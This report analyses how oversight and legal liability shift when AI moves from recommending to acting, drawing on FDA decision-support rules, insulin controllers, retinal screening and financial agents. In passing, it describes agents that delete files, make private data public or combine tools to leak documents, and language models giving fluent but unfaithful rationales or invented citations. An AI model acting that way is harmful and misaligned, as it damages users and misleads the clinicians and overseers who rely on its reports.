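# How oversight and liability should change when AI moves from advising to executing

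## From recommendation to action

An AI system is *advising* when its output has no effect until a person adopts it, as when software suggests a drug dose and a nurse decides whether to give it. It is *executing* when its output takes effect without a person approving that particular action, as when a pump delivers the dose by itself. Lawmakers have drawn similar lines in separate fields, sometimes long before they were considering AI. US medical device law exempts some advisory software if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Financial law distinguishes advisers from managers with discretionary authority, who may trade for a client without asking about each trade.

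AI agents, which plan steps towards a goal and carry them out through software tools, have made the distinction between recommending and acting matter in many more places. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on AI in retail finance, noted that agents were effectively absent from industry surveys two years earlier. It reported that more than half of industry respondents were now piloting or deploying them, though mostly within a limited scope and under human oversight.

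### Four stages, one model

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish four of the stages a calculation passes through before it changes anything in the world: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For example, a person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin from outside the body to keep blood sugar in a safe range. A system might predict that the patient's blood sugar will be too high in half an hour and recommend three units of insulin. A person or a system then decides to give that dose, and execution is the delivery of the insulin.

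Darapaneni and colleagues offer this as a working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy. It is useful mainly because different things go wrong at each stage. A prediction can be inaccurate. A recommendation can rest on bad grounds, such as a document that does not support it. At the decision stage, whoever adopts the recommendation may do so by reflex instead of exercising judgement. At the execution stage, the system may act without authority or do something that no one can undo.

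*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) sorts financial AI into four settings (assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously) and points out that the underlying model may be the same in each. The insulin dose and a portfolio rebalance show the settings side by side. In the rebalance, a client with $100,000 wants 60% of it in shares and 40% in bonds. A rise in share prices has moved the split to 68% and 32%, so restoring it means selling $8,000 of shares and buying bonds.

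| Setting | Insulin dose | Portfolio rebalance | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Displays glucose readings | Shows that shares have reached 68% | Working out what to do, deciding, doing it |
| Recommend | Suggests three units | Suggests selling $8,000 of shares | Deciding and doing it |
| Act after approval | Prepares the dose, delivers it once the patient confirms | Prepares the orders, sends them once the client confirms | Deciding |
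| Act alone | Calculates and delivers the dose | Trades whenever the split drifts too far | Setting limits beforehand, checking afterwards |

"Act after approval" is an awkward case because the software both makes the recommendation and carries it out, and a person only decides whether it should proceed. It still counts as advising under the definitions above, because nothing happens until someone approves. How effective that approval is as a check is a separate question.

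For insulin, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has separate device types for at least three of the four settings. For informing, eCFR's *Continuous glucose monitor data management system*, an entry in the online code of federal regulations, covers software that collects and correlates past readings but does not calculate doses or recommend treatment. For recommending, FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) covers software that takes readings from a glucose sensor and suggests changes to a patient's insulin therapy, provided its maker does not intend it for automated dosing. For acting alone, FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates a dose and commands a connected pump to deliver it. The product behind that last classification was Tandem's Control-IQ. According to a clearance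 document republished by Innolitics, Control-IQ raises, lowers or suspends the background flow of insulin, and can add a correction dose when it predicts that glucose will pass a set threshold.

### What turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the usual parts: the model, its instructions, a memory, some ability to plan, and tools through which it can write to databases, control devices or make payments.

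Suppose an investor tells an agent to keep a portfolio at 60/40. The model drafts a plan and calls a tool, a function that the brokerage's software runs, which returns the current holdings as text. The model works out which orders would restore the split, calls a second tool to place them, reads the confirmations, and revises the plan if an order has failed. The second call requires a credential, a key or login that the broker's system accepts as proof of authority to trade. Without it, the same model with the same plan could only list suggested orders.

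*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over to the agent. In our example, the investor chose a 60/40 split and left the agent to decide which shares to sell, when, and through what sequence of steps. Unexpected behaviour comes from this solution autonomy.

IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and their permissions, while autonomy is how freely it can choose among those things. An agent with read-only access to a brokerage account might have a lot of autonomy and still be unable to lose money directly. Permissions are hard to judge one at a time, though. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a tool that reads files and a tool that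 sends email are each harmless alone, but together they let an agent leak confidential documents.

An approval step stops the system until a person allows the next action. Engineers have long graded automation by the human's role; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. Mills and IMDA both borrow their scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, which names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. When the user is an approver, the agent prompts them only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, and the user may set the conditions for these prompts before the agent starts. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

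So where a product lets users remove the conditions altogether, a user who is tired of the prompts can switch from approver to observer. The agent then goes from advising to executing without any change by the developer. Some insulin pumps have a similar switch. The Omnipod 5, whose algorithm FDA (2025) cleared as an automated controller, has a manual mode in which the algorithm is off and an automated mode in which it controls delivery using recent glucose readings. A single product can therefore fall on either side of the line on the same day, which is a problem for any rule that classifies products once, before sale.

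### What changes when the AI executes

The most basic change is that no one has to adopt the output before it takes effect. FDA's risk lists for the two kinds of insulin software reflect this. The list for software that recommends includes the risk that someone misinterprets the results and makes a bad clinical decision, while the first risk listed for the automated controller is harm from inappropriate drug delivery. A reader may catch an error in a recommendation or make it worse, but an error in the controller takes effect as soon as the pump carries out the command.

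Agents also take many actions in quick succession. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who can't meaningfully review intermediate steps as fast as they arrive, and who stop paying close attention but keep approving them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that as chains of action get longer and more complex, it becomes impossible for people to approve each one. Speed also multiplies mistakes. An agent that misreads 68% as 86% sells $26,000 of shares instead of $8,000, and if it manages a thousand accounts, it could repeat the error in all of them before any client opens a statement.

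Some of these actions are irreversible. The client can buy back the shares, but only at the market price at the time and perhaps with a tax bill. Insulin is harder to reverse, because once it is in the body, the patient can only counteract it, usually with sugar. Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that delete files or make private data public. A backup may restore the files, but it can't make the data private again.

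When AI executes decisions, examiners also lose a person they could question. A loan officer can explain why they refused an applicant, but when an AI agent refuses one, the examiner has to rely on the lender's records, and the model may have changed since the decision. In an experiment on credit data, Han found that a routine model update changed one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original denial.

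Execution can still be the better choice, because waiting for approval has drawbacks too. An insulin pump that had to wake its owner before suspending insulin would be worse than one that acted on its own. Mills expects retail finance to adopt controls graded by risk, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or matter a lot to a customer.

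### Who answers for harm

An AI system in use involves at least three parties. The *developer* builds it, the *deployer* puts it into service, often after adapting it, and the *user* instructs it. Reed and colleagues argue that none of them has the full picture, because developers know their model's limitations but not how people will use it, while users know their own purposes but may not know how the model can fail. There may also be a *reviewer*, who is supposed to check an output before or after it takes effect. Courts have a few older doctrines for dividing responsibility among such parties.

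*Negligence* is the failure to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position (for a doctor, a reasonably competent doctor), and caused the harm by doing so.

Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This liability ordinarily covers bodily injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it fits the insulin pump much better than the rebalance.

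*Fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. A portfolio manager who owes this duty may not quietly steer the client into funds that pay the manager a commission, even if the funds later do well.

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal. What the agent does within the authority granted generally binds the principal, and an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. An AI agent is not a legal person, so these rules apply to it by analogy at most. Reed and colleagues consider that analogy and a rival one, in which the AI is a machine that its user chose. They conclude that neither makes responsibility absolute, because both depend on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took against them. That conclusion seems insufficiently justified for employers, who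 are liable for an employee's negligence however carefully they hired and supervised. But this liability requires the employee to have been negligent, and it is unclear what negligence would mean for software, which has no duty of care.

The remaining term, *automation bias*, comes from psychology and means the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system suggests. According to Computer Weekly, IMDA describes it as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past, which implies that people may check a better system less carefully. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of this tendency. It matters for liability because a reviewer may take the legal blame for accepting a bad suggestion even when the volume of work, or the way the software presented the suggestion, made acceptance likely.

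### The question

Where should the legal line between advising and executing fall, and what should change when a system crosses it?

The simplest way to separate advice from execution is to ask whether a person approved the action. This test is easy to apply, but adding an approval button is enough to get around it. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent proposes restructuring loans or freezing accounts, with a human reviewing some three hundred proposals a day. Over eight hours without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The EU's Court of Justice has already faced the same problem under data protection law, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. On their reading, the court treated the credit score itself as the decision because the lender simply adopted it. A rule based on that approach would treat rubber-stamped advice as execution. It would also depend on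 what reviewers do in practice, which a developer can hardly know in advance and a court may struggle to establish afterwards.

For Mills, an agent's regulatory significance depends on what it may do and how much it decides for itself, as well as on whether someone must approve its actions. A pump controller that can deliver one drug and an agent with full control of a brokerage account may both act alone, but the second is free to do far more. Crossing the line from advising to executing, wherever that line falls, could change what a developer must prove before sale, what limits and records a deployer must maintain, or who pays for harm, and these need not all change at the same point.

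## When a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation

The US exemption for advisory software that a clinician can check removes the software from FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The clinician reading the output may then be the only person who checks it.

Congress made this distinction in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section, codified in *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including billing and appointment systems. Section 520(o)(1)(E) covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps health care professionals make decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. FDA explains how it interprets that provision in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance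 dated January 29 that binds neither the agency nor developers.

The exemption applies to functions, not whole products. If an app has one exempt function and one device function, FDA cannot regulate the exempt function as a device, though it may look at how that function affects the device function.

### The four criteria

FDA divides the provision into four criteria, and a function has to meet all of them:

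1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about the patient or general, such as a clinical guideline.
3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
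4. The developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's inputs. FDA defines a "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the readings of a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Software that adjusts insulin using those readings therefore can't use this exemption, even if a doctor approves every change. FDA acknowledges a continuum between one sample and continuous sampling. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), a National Law Review commentary by lawyers at Polsinelli, criticizes the guidance for doing little to identify where on that continuum a pattern begins. FDA's examples put a patient's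 average daily step count on the exempt side and five consecutive intervals between heartbeats on the other.

Criterion 3 separates supporting a professional's judgement from replacing or directing it. The FDA accepts software that offers options, including a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, but not software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, such as a program that indicates whether to transfer a suspected stroke patient to a major stroke centre. In practice the difference can be slight, because a ranked list with one obvious favourite may influence a tired doctor about as much as a directive would.

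The recipient also has to be a professional. FDA's definition includes nurses, pharmacists, social workers and technologists, but not patients or their caregivers.

### What the clinician should be able to see

For criterion 4, FDA recommends a set of disclosures in the software or its labelling, but developers may use another approach if it also enables independent review. The table shows these recommendations alongside one of FDA's hypothetical products, which suggests follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram.

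| Subject | What FDA recommends showing | What the mammogram software shows |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose, the intended professional user and the patient population | All of these |
| Inputs | Which information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality it must have | Too little to tell what it takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report |
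| Method | A plain-language summary of the general approach, such as a statistical model or an expert panel | That the developer trained an algorithm on a large dataset |
| Data | Enough for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients | 100,000 cases from 10 sites, with no breakdown by site, breast density or ethnicity |
| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including any groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable | A performance summary, without details of how independent the validation data were |
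| This patient | Relevant facts and unknowns, such as missing or corrupted inputs | Nothing on which variables most influenced the recommendation |

The mammogram software analyzes the radiologist's report, not the image, and gives a list of options to a professional who has enough time to consider them. FDA still classifies it as a device, solely because the professional can't see enough information to review the basis for those options.

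Two more of FDA's examples show how disclosure affects whether software is regulated as a device. Both products search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. FDA treats the cancer software as exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. The depression software is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches. Its developer could presumably make it exempt by adding this information, without changing the ranking algorithm.

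Independent review is easiest when the software applies published rules. For example, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by comparing the patient's record with practice guidelines. It names the guidelines, describes how the patient matches their criteria, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. A kidney specialist could apply the same guidelines by hand and compare the results.

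A doctor may not read a forty-page validation report between appointments, so more disclosure isn't always better. The FDA wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. It adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their approach works.

### Why urgent tasks fail

According to FDA, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet criterion 4 because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its recommendation. Disclosing more information does not solve this problem, since it does not give the professional more time.

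FDA's second reason is automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the software gave no prompt (errors of omission). FDA believes urgency strengthens this bias by leaving less time to consider other information. It therefore treats an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device function even though the alarm only notifies a professional. FDA is willing to leave alone a program that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative care or referral to a surgeon, but not one that does the same for acute back pain after an injury.

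FDA sets no general cut-off for how soon a decision must be made to count as urgent. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, gives a response within 24 hours as an example. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from another firm, lists the cut-off among the questions that FDA has left open since 2022. FDA's examples don't settle it either. In one, a program suggests intravenous fluids for a hospital patient based on daily blood tests. FDA says this program can be exempt if it meets criterion 4, even though the doctor presumably has to choose the fluids that same day.

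Cooley also objects that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute, and that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice. One old paper from another field is thin support for a rule that covers so much medical software. But experiments on automation bias in medicine could supply better support, so the weakness may lie in the citation more than in the claim. The second objection misses FDA's argument. Doctors can decide quickly, but they may not be able to check a program's reasoning in the same few minutes, and if they can't, their approval adds little. Even if FDA treats a sepsis alarm as a device, the developer can still sell it after meeting the agency's requirements.

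The argument about time also applies outside medicine. The loan reviewer with 96 seconds for each proposal has a similar problem, though the cause is volume rather than urgency.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. The guidance interpreted the criteria much more narrowly than the 2019 draft had, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. The 2022 text, transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, relies heavily on automation bias. FDA reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer as correct than to question it, so software offering only one recommendation failed criterion 3. Software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed for the same reason. Software for urgent decisions also failed, because FDA considered it to be directing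 professionals instead of supporting them.

Critics thought that FDA had narrowed the exemption Congress intended. According to the National Law Review, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb was among those who worried that developers would deliberately limit their products to avoid regulation. Covington notes that developers also seemed to need to offer a list of options for every situation, even when only one was clinically appropriate. Adding treatments that nobody should choose does little to protect against automation bias.

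The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The January 29 version removed two leftover references to urgency but did not otherwise change the policy.

The main change affects software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Cooley's description of such software as potentially non-device is looser than FDA's text, under which a specific output still fails criterion 3. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day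 in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, read the policy as a revocable decision not to regulate these products. A developer relying on it therefore has less security than one whose product meets the statutory criteria.

Covington and the National Law Review both point out that FDA doesn't explain how anyone should establish that only one option is appropriate. This matters because in some products the software itself will determine this. One of FDA's examples is a diagnostic program that displays several possibilities for some patients and only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the program wrongly rules out an alternative, the doctor sees a single answer when a list would have helped.

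FDA also moved its discussion of urgency and the level of automation from criterion 3 to criterion 4. This changes the status of hardly any products. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that urgent software was already a device, and that FDA's examples now describe it as failing both criteria. Criterion 4 still seems the better place for this discussion, because software that advises in an emergency is still making a recommendation, but the clinician has no opportunity to review it.

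Finally, FDA relaxed what it expects developers to disclose. In the 2022 text, it asked them to summarize the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations. In the 2026 text, it asks them to summarize the "general approach", which *could* include the logic or methods. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the old expectations were virtually impossible to meet, and they welcome the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. They also ask whether FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

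### One risk estimate in five versions

One of the FDA's examples is a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks. Small changes to this example show which features matter.

In the basic version, the program uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, to give a professional a risk estimate to consider. In 2022, FDA considered this a device because it was a risk score. FDA now intends not to regulate it if it meets the other criteria, including the one on independent review. A doctor can look at the inputs, compare the estimate with published research and decide whether it makes sense for this patient.

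Next, suppose that the program predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours. The inputs are the same, and a doctor still makes the decision, but FDA oversees this version. The doctor would need to act on a high score at once, which leaves little time to examine its basis. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that it is unclear how far ahead a program must predict to qualify for enforcement discretion. A one-week forecast might or might not qualify.

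A third version returns to the longer time frame but adds data on the patient's genetic variants that have no established relevance to the recommendation. FDA regulates this version too but doesn't say which criterion it fails. There are at least two candidates. Genetic sequence data count as a pattern under criterion 1. FDA also expects the relevance of medical information to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed research, and a doctor can hardly judge how much a variant adds to the risk if medicine hasn't established that it adds any. Software that uses genetic information can still be exempt, for example if the doctor types in a lung cancer mutation found by an FDA-authorised test and the software lists the matching approved drugs. If the software instead reads the raw variant file from a sequencing machine, it is a device.

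If the original estimate goes to the patient instead of the doctor, it becomes a device function, however well the program explains itself, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. FDA's closest example is a program that helps a patient with diabetes calculate an insulin dose. It fails criterion 3 because its user is not a professional and criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules against some low-risk patient software under other policies, but Covington notes that FDA announced nothing new for health chatbots or symptom checkers in the 2026 guidance.

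The guidance has no example of software that places an order itself, so the status of a fifth version has to be inferred. Suppose the program finds a high long-term risk and sends a prescription for a cholesterol-lowering drug straight to the pharmacy. This almost certainly falls outside the exemption, because a prescription already sent is not a recommendation to a professional and leaves the professional nothing to decide after reviewing its basis. If the program only drafts the prescription and waits for a signature, the draft is much more like a single recommendation, and FDA might leave it alone if the drug were the only appropriate option. A version that sends the prescription after an hour unless the doctor cancels it is harder to classify, but it probably falls outside the exemption too, because a doctor who never opens the message has relied on the software completely.

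Only the fifth version executes anything. The 24-hour, genetic and patient versions all leave the decision to a person, but FDA still regulates them. The exemption therefore covers only advice that a trained reader has the information and time to disagree with, rather than everything short of execution.

### Intended review and actual review

Under the statute, a software function qualifies if its purpose is to enable independent review and it is "not the intent" that professionals rely primarily on its recommendations. The four criteria don't cover whether professionals rely primarily on them in practice. If a hospital gives its pharmacists so many recommendations that they accept each one after a glance, the software's status stays the same.

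This kind of rule avoids a problem with the SCHUFA approach, which is that a developer can hardly know in advance how the law will treat its product. If a program's status depended on how people actually used it, the same program might count as a device in one hospital and be exempt in another.

But such a rule can fail to protect what it is meant to protect. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the same weakness in European device law, which uses intended purpose to distinguish AI that informs a clinical decision from AI that drives it, even though AI's influence in practice depends on how clinicians behave. The usability testing that FDA suggests helps a little, because a test with real clinicians could show whether they understand the explanation, though it would be less useful for showing whether they still read it six months later.

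Under section 520(o)(3), the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring exempt software back under device law after finding that use of a function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must consider the likelihood and severity of harm, the setting in which people will use the software, and whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the recommendation. That last factor reflects actual working conditions more closely than criterion 4 does. The process is slow, however, because the Secretary must publish a proposed order with the supporting evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment before making it final.

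### Data type is a poor guide to autonomy

Criterion 1 depends on what kind of data the software analyzes, not on how much it decides. A program that analyzes an image and gives a doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses is a device, even though the doctor makes the choice. So is a program that analyzes five heartbeat intervals and only recommends follow-up testing. If a radiologist first describes an image in words, software that works from the description can be exempt.

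FDA explains the criterion mostly by history, since it has regulated products that analyse images and signals as devices for many years. One could also defend it as a rough proxy for whether a doctor can check the basis of a recommendation. A doctor can read a blood pressure of 120/80 but can't check by eye what an algorithm extracted from thousands of data points. The proxy is very rough, though, because radiologists routinely interpret images themselves.

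It also fits general-purpose AI badly. FDA counts a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took the picture for that purpose. A chatbot for doctors might therefore be exempt when it answers a typed description of a rash but perform a device function when the doctor attaches a photograph, even though its power to act is the same in both cases.

### Checking a language model's answer

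Criterion 4 is hardest to apply to language models. A developer could disclose that its product is a large language model that retrieves passages from clinical guidelines, and report its average accuracy on a set of test cases. That may satisfy the request for a "general approach", but it doesn't help a doctor determine whether the answer about a particular patient is right.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis with a focus on children, argues that language models fail the requirement that a clinician be able to check the basis of a recommendation, if that requirement is taken seriously. One reason is that a model bases its answer on internal probability calculations that no clinician can inspect. Any explanation it gives afterwards is just more output and may be fluent but inaccurate. Another reason is that its citations may be invented or may not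 support the claim, which a clinician can discover only by opening each source. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, likewise finds that models can produce rationales that read well but don't reliably reflect how they reached their recommendations.

The argument about internal calculations seems to prove too much, because it would apply equally to a colleague's second opinion. Doctors can't inspect a colleague's neurons, and the colleague's stated reasons may not be what really persuaded them. But doctors can check whether those reasons are true and sufficient. If a model recommends a lower dose because the patient has poor kidney function and the drug's label specifies a reduction in such cases, the doctor can verify both facts, however the model arrived at its recommendation. The statute refers to the basis for the recommendations that the software *presents*,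 which leaves room for this kind of review.

The problem with citations is more serious because it affects what the doctor would check. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that studies of language models used for clinical decision support estimate that the models hallucinate, or make things up, 8 to 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a doctor who doesn't know which answers contain errors has to check them all. If an answer cites five sources and each takes two minutes to open and read, the review takes ten minutes, which could be most of an appointment. Even then, the doctor may not notice a contraindication that the model left out. A product that links each claim to the exact passage behind it would make review much faster and would have a better case under criterion 4 than one that only describes its training.

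FDA has not explained how a language model could meet the criteria, though its guidance includes AI techniques in a list of methods that a developer might summarise. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI grades software by how far it acts on its own but, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), does not settle which functions are devices. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

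In October 2026, provider groups were lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups were discussing regulated devices, but if doctors are poorly placed to evaluate software that FDA oversees, they are probably no better placed to evaluate similar software that it doesn't.

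## How device regulators treat software that acts

Software with a medical purpose is a device unless the decision support exemption covers it, and FDA decides what its developer must prove. That burden does not always rise with the software's independence. An insulin controller that acts every few minutes, a program that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor, and an app that tells patients how much insulin to inject have reached the US market on very different evidence.

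US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices mostly have to follow general rules, such as registration and truthful labelling. Class II devices may also have to meet *special controls*, which FDA writes for a particular type of device. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. For a Class II device, the developer usually files a 510(k) submission to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If there is no such product and the risk is low to moderate, the developer can make a De Novo request, and FDA may create a new device type with its own special controls.

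### Insulin without approval of each dose

A closed-loop system measures the patient and adjusts treatment itself. For insulin, a sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading about every five minutes to a controller, which predicts future glucose levels and adjusts the pump. Tandem's Control-IQ predicts glucose levels 30 minutes ahead. It suspends the background flow of insulin if the predicted value is below 70 mg/dL and reduces the flow if the value is below 112.5. It increases the flow if the value is above 160, and above 180 it can add a correction dose, at most once an hour.

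Suppose Control-IQ predicts a glucose level of 190 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by about 40 mg/dL. Reaching the controller's target of 110 would take two units. Control-IQ gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units, and keeps measuring. Giving less at first makes sense because the controller can add insulin later but can't remove any.

FDA's special controls for these insulin controllers cover more than the algorithm. The developer must provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and a human factors study testing whether people can operate the device safely. It must also specify which sensors and pumps may connect to the controller. Even a perfect algorithm will calculate too much insulin if a sensor gives it a falsely high reading.

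Treatment also has to remain safe when the connection drops. After about 20 minutes without sensor readings, Control-IQ stops adjusting insulin delivery, and the pump returns to the background rate in the patient's settings. The patient then tests with a finger prick and chooses any extra doses manually. Switching the pump off instead could make someone with type 1 diabetes dangerously ill within hours. The fallback works because a pump with preset rates was an accepted treatment before anyone automated it. An AI agent that fails halfway through a series of medical orders may have no such safe state to return to.

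Brown and colleagues tested Control-IQ in a six-month randomised trial, published in 2019, with 168 people who had type 1 diabetes. The control group also used glucose sensors and pumps, but without the closed loop. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. For this narrow task, letting the software act gave better average results than leaving insulin adjustments to patients.

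The regulatory burden has also fallen over time, even for a controller that does more by itself. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system of this kind in the US, adjusted only the background flow of insulin and went through premarket approval in 2016. Control-IQ also gives correction doses, but in 2019 FDA granted it a De Novo request and put its device type in Class II, a lower class than the 670G's. This was presumably because FDA now had enough experience to specify what a safe controller needed.

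Devices in a lower class still needed trials. When FDA extended the use of Insulet's SmartAdjust controller from type 1 diabetes to adults with type 2, it reviewed a 13-week study of 289 people with type 2.

### A diagnosis that no doctor reads

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member in a primary care office photographs both of the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being screened again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it makes neither recommendation. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo route and described it as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

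Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) ran the trial behind the authorisation. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took a more extensive set of images of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre graded them. The trial therefore tested the software with the kind of operator who would use it in practice, and compared its results with a more thorough examination than most patients would get.

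The main results cover the 819 participants with usable data:

| | Disease beyond the mild stage | No disease beyond the mild stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software says see a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Software says return in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The software caught 173 of the 198 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both rates beat the targets that the investigators had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the margin on sensitivity was thin, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, about 82% to 91%, included the target.

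False alarms are easier to catch than false all-clears. The 65 people with a false alarm would see a specialist, who could correct the mistake, but nobody would recheck the 25 with a false all-clear until their next screening at the earliest. IDx-DR never treats anyone, but its negative results, much like the pump's doses, take effect without a clinician's judgement.

FDA also limited the software to detecting one disease, using one model of camera, in adults not previously diagnosed with retinopathy. The special controls for its device type require clinical performance data, a training programme for operators, and a protocol for assessing later changes to the software.

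### UpDoc

In December 2025, FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes (FDA, 2025). A clinician first chooses the patient's insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing or talking to the app. A separate part of the software applies the clinician's rule and sends the patient the next dose to take.

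Suppose the clinician's rule raises the dose by 10% whenever average morning glucose over three days is above 130 mg/dL. A patient taking 20 units reports morning readings of 150, 155 and 160. The average is 155, so the app tells the patient to take 22 units. By default, no adjustment can exceed 20%, so even a badly chosen rule could not raise this patient's dose above 24 units in one step.

If the patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

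UpDoc is advising under the definitions used here, because nothing happens until the patient injects. For the clinician it is closer to executing, because it sends patients new instructions without anyone at the clinic approving each one. That leaves the decision to follow the advice with the patient, who has the least training to question it.

FDA cleared UpDoc through a 510(k), as equivalent to an older insulin dose calculator, d-Nav. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The evidence consisted of software documentation, including cybersecurity, and human factors studies with patients and clinicians. Those studies can show that people use the app without dangerous mistakes, but not that their diabetes improves.

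The argument for skipping a trial is that UpDoc, like the older d-Nav, only carries out a plan a clinician has already chosen. But UpDoc is less restricted than d-Nav in two ways. According to FDA, d-Nav raises doses at most once a week, while UpDoc can raise them every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. The 20% cap is also only a default, which the clinician can change. Good clinicians will presumably use that freedom well, but it makes their initial choices an important part of the safety case.

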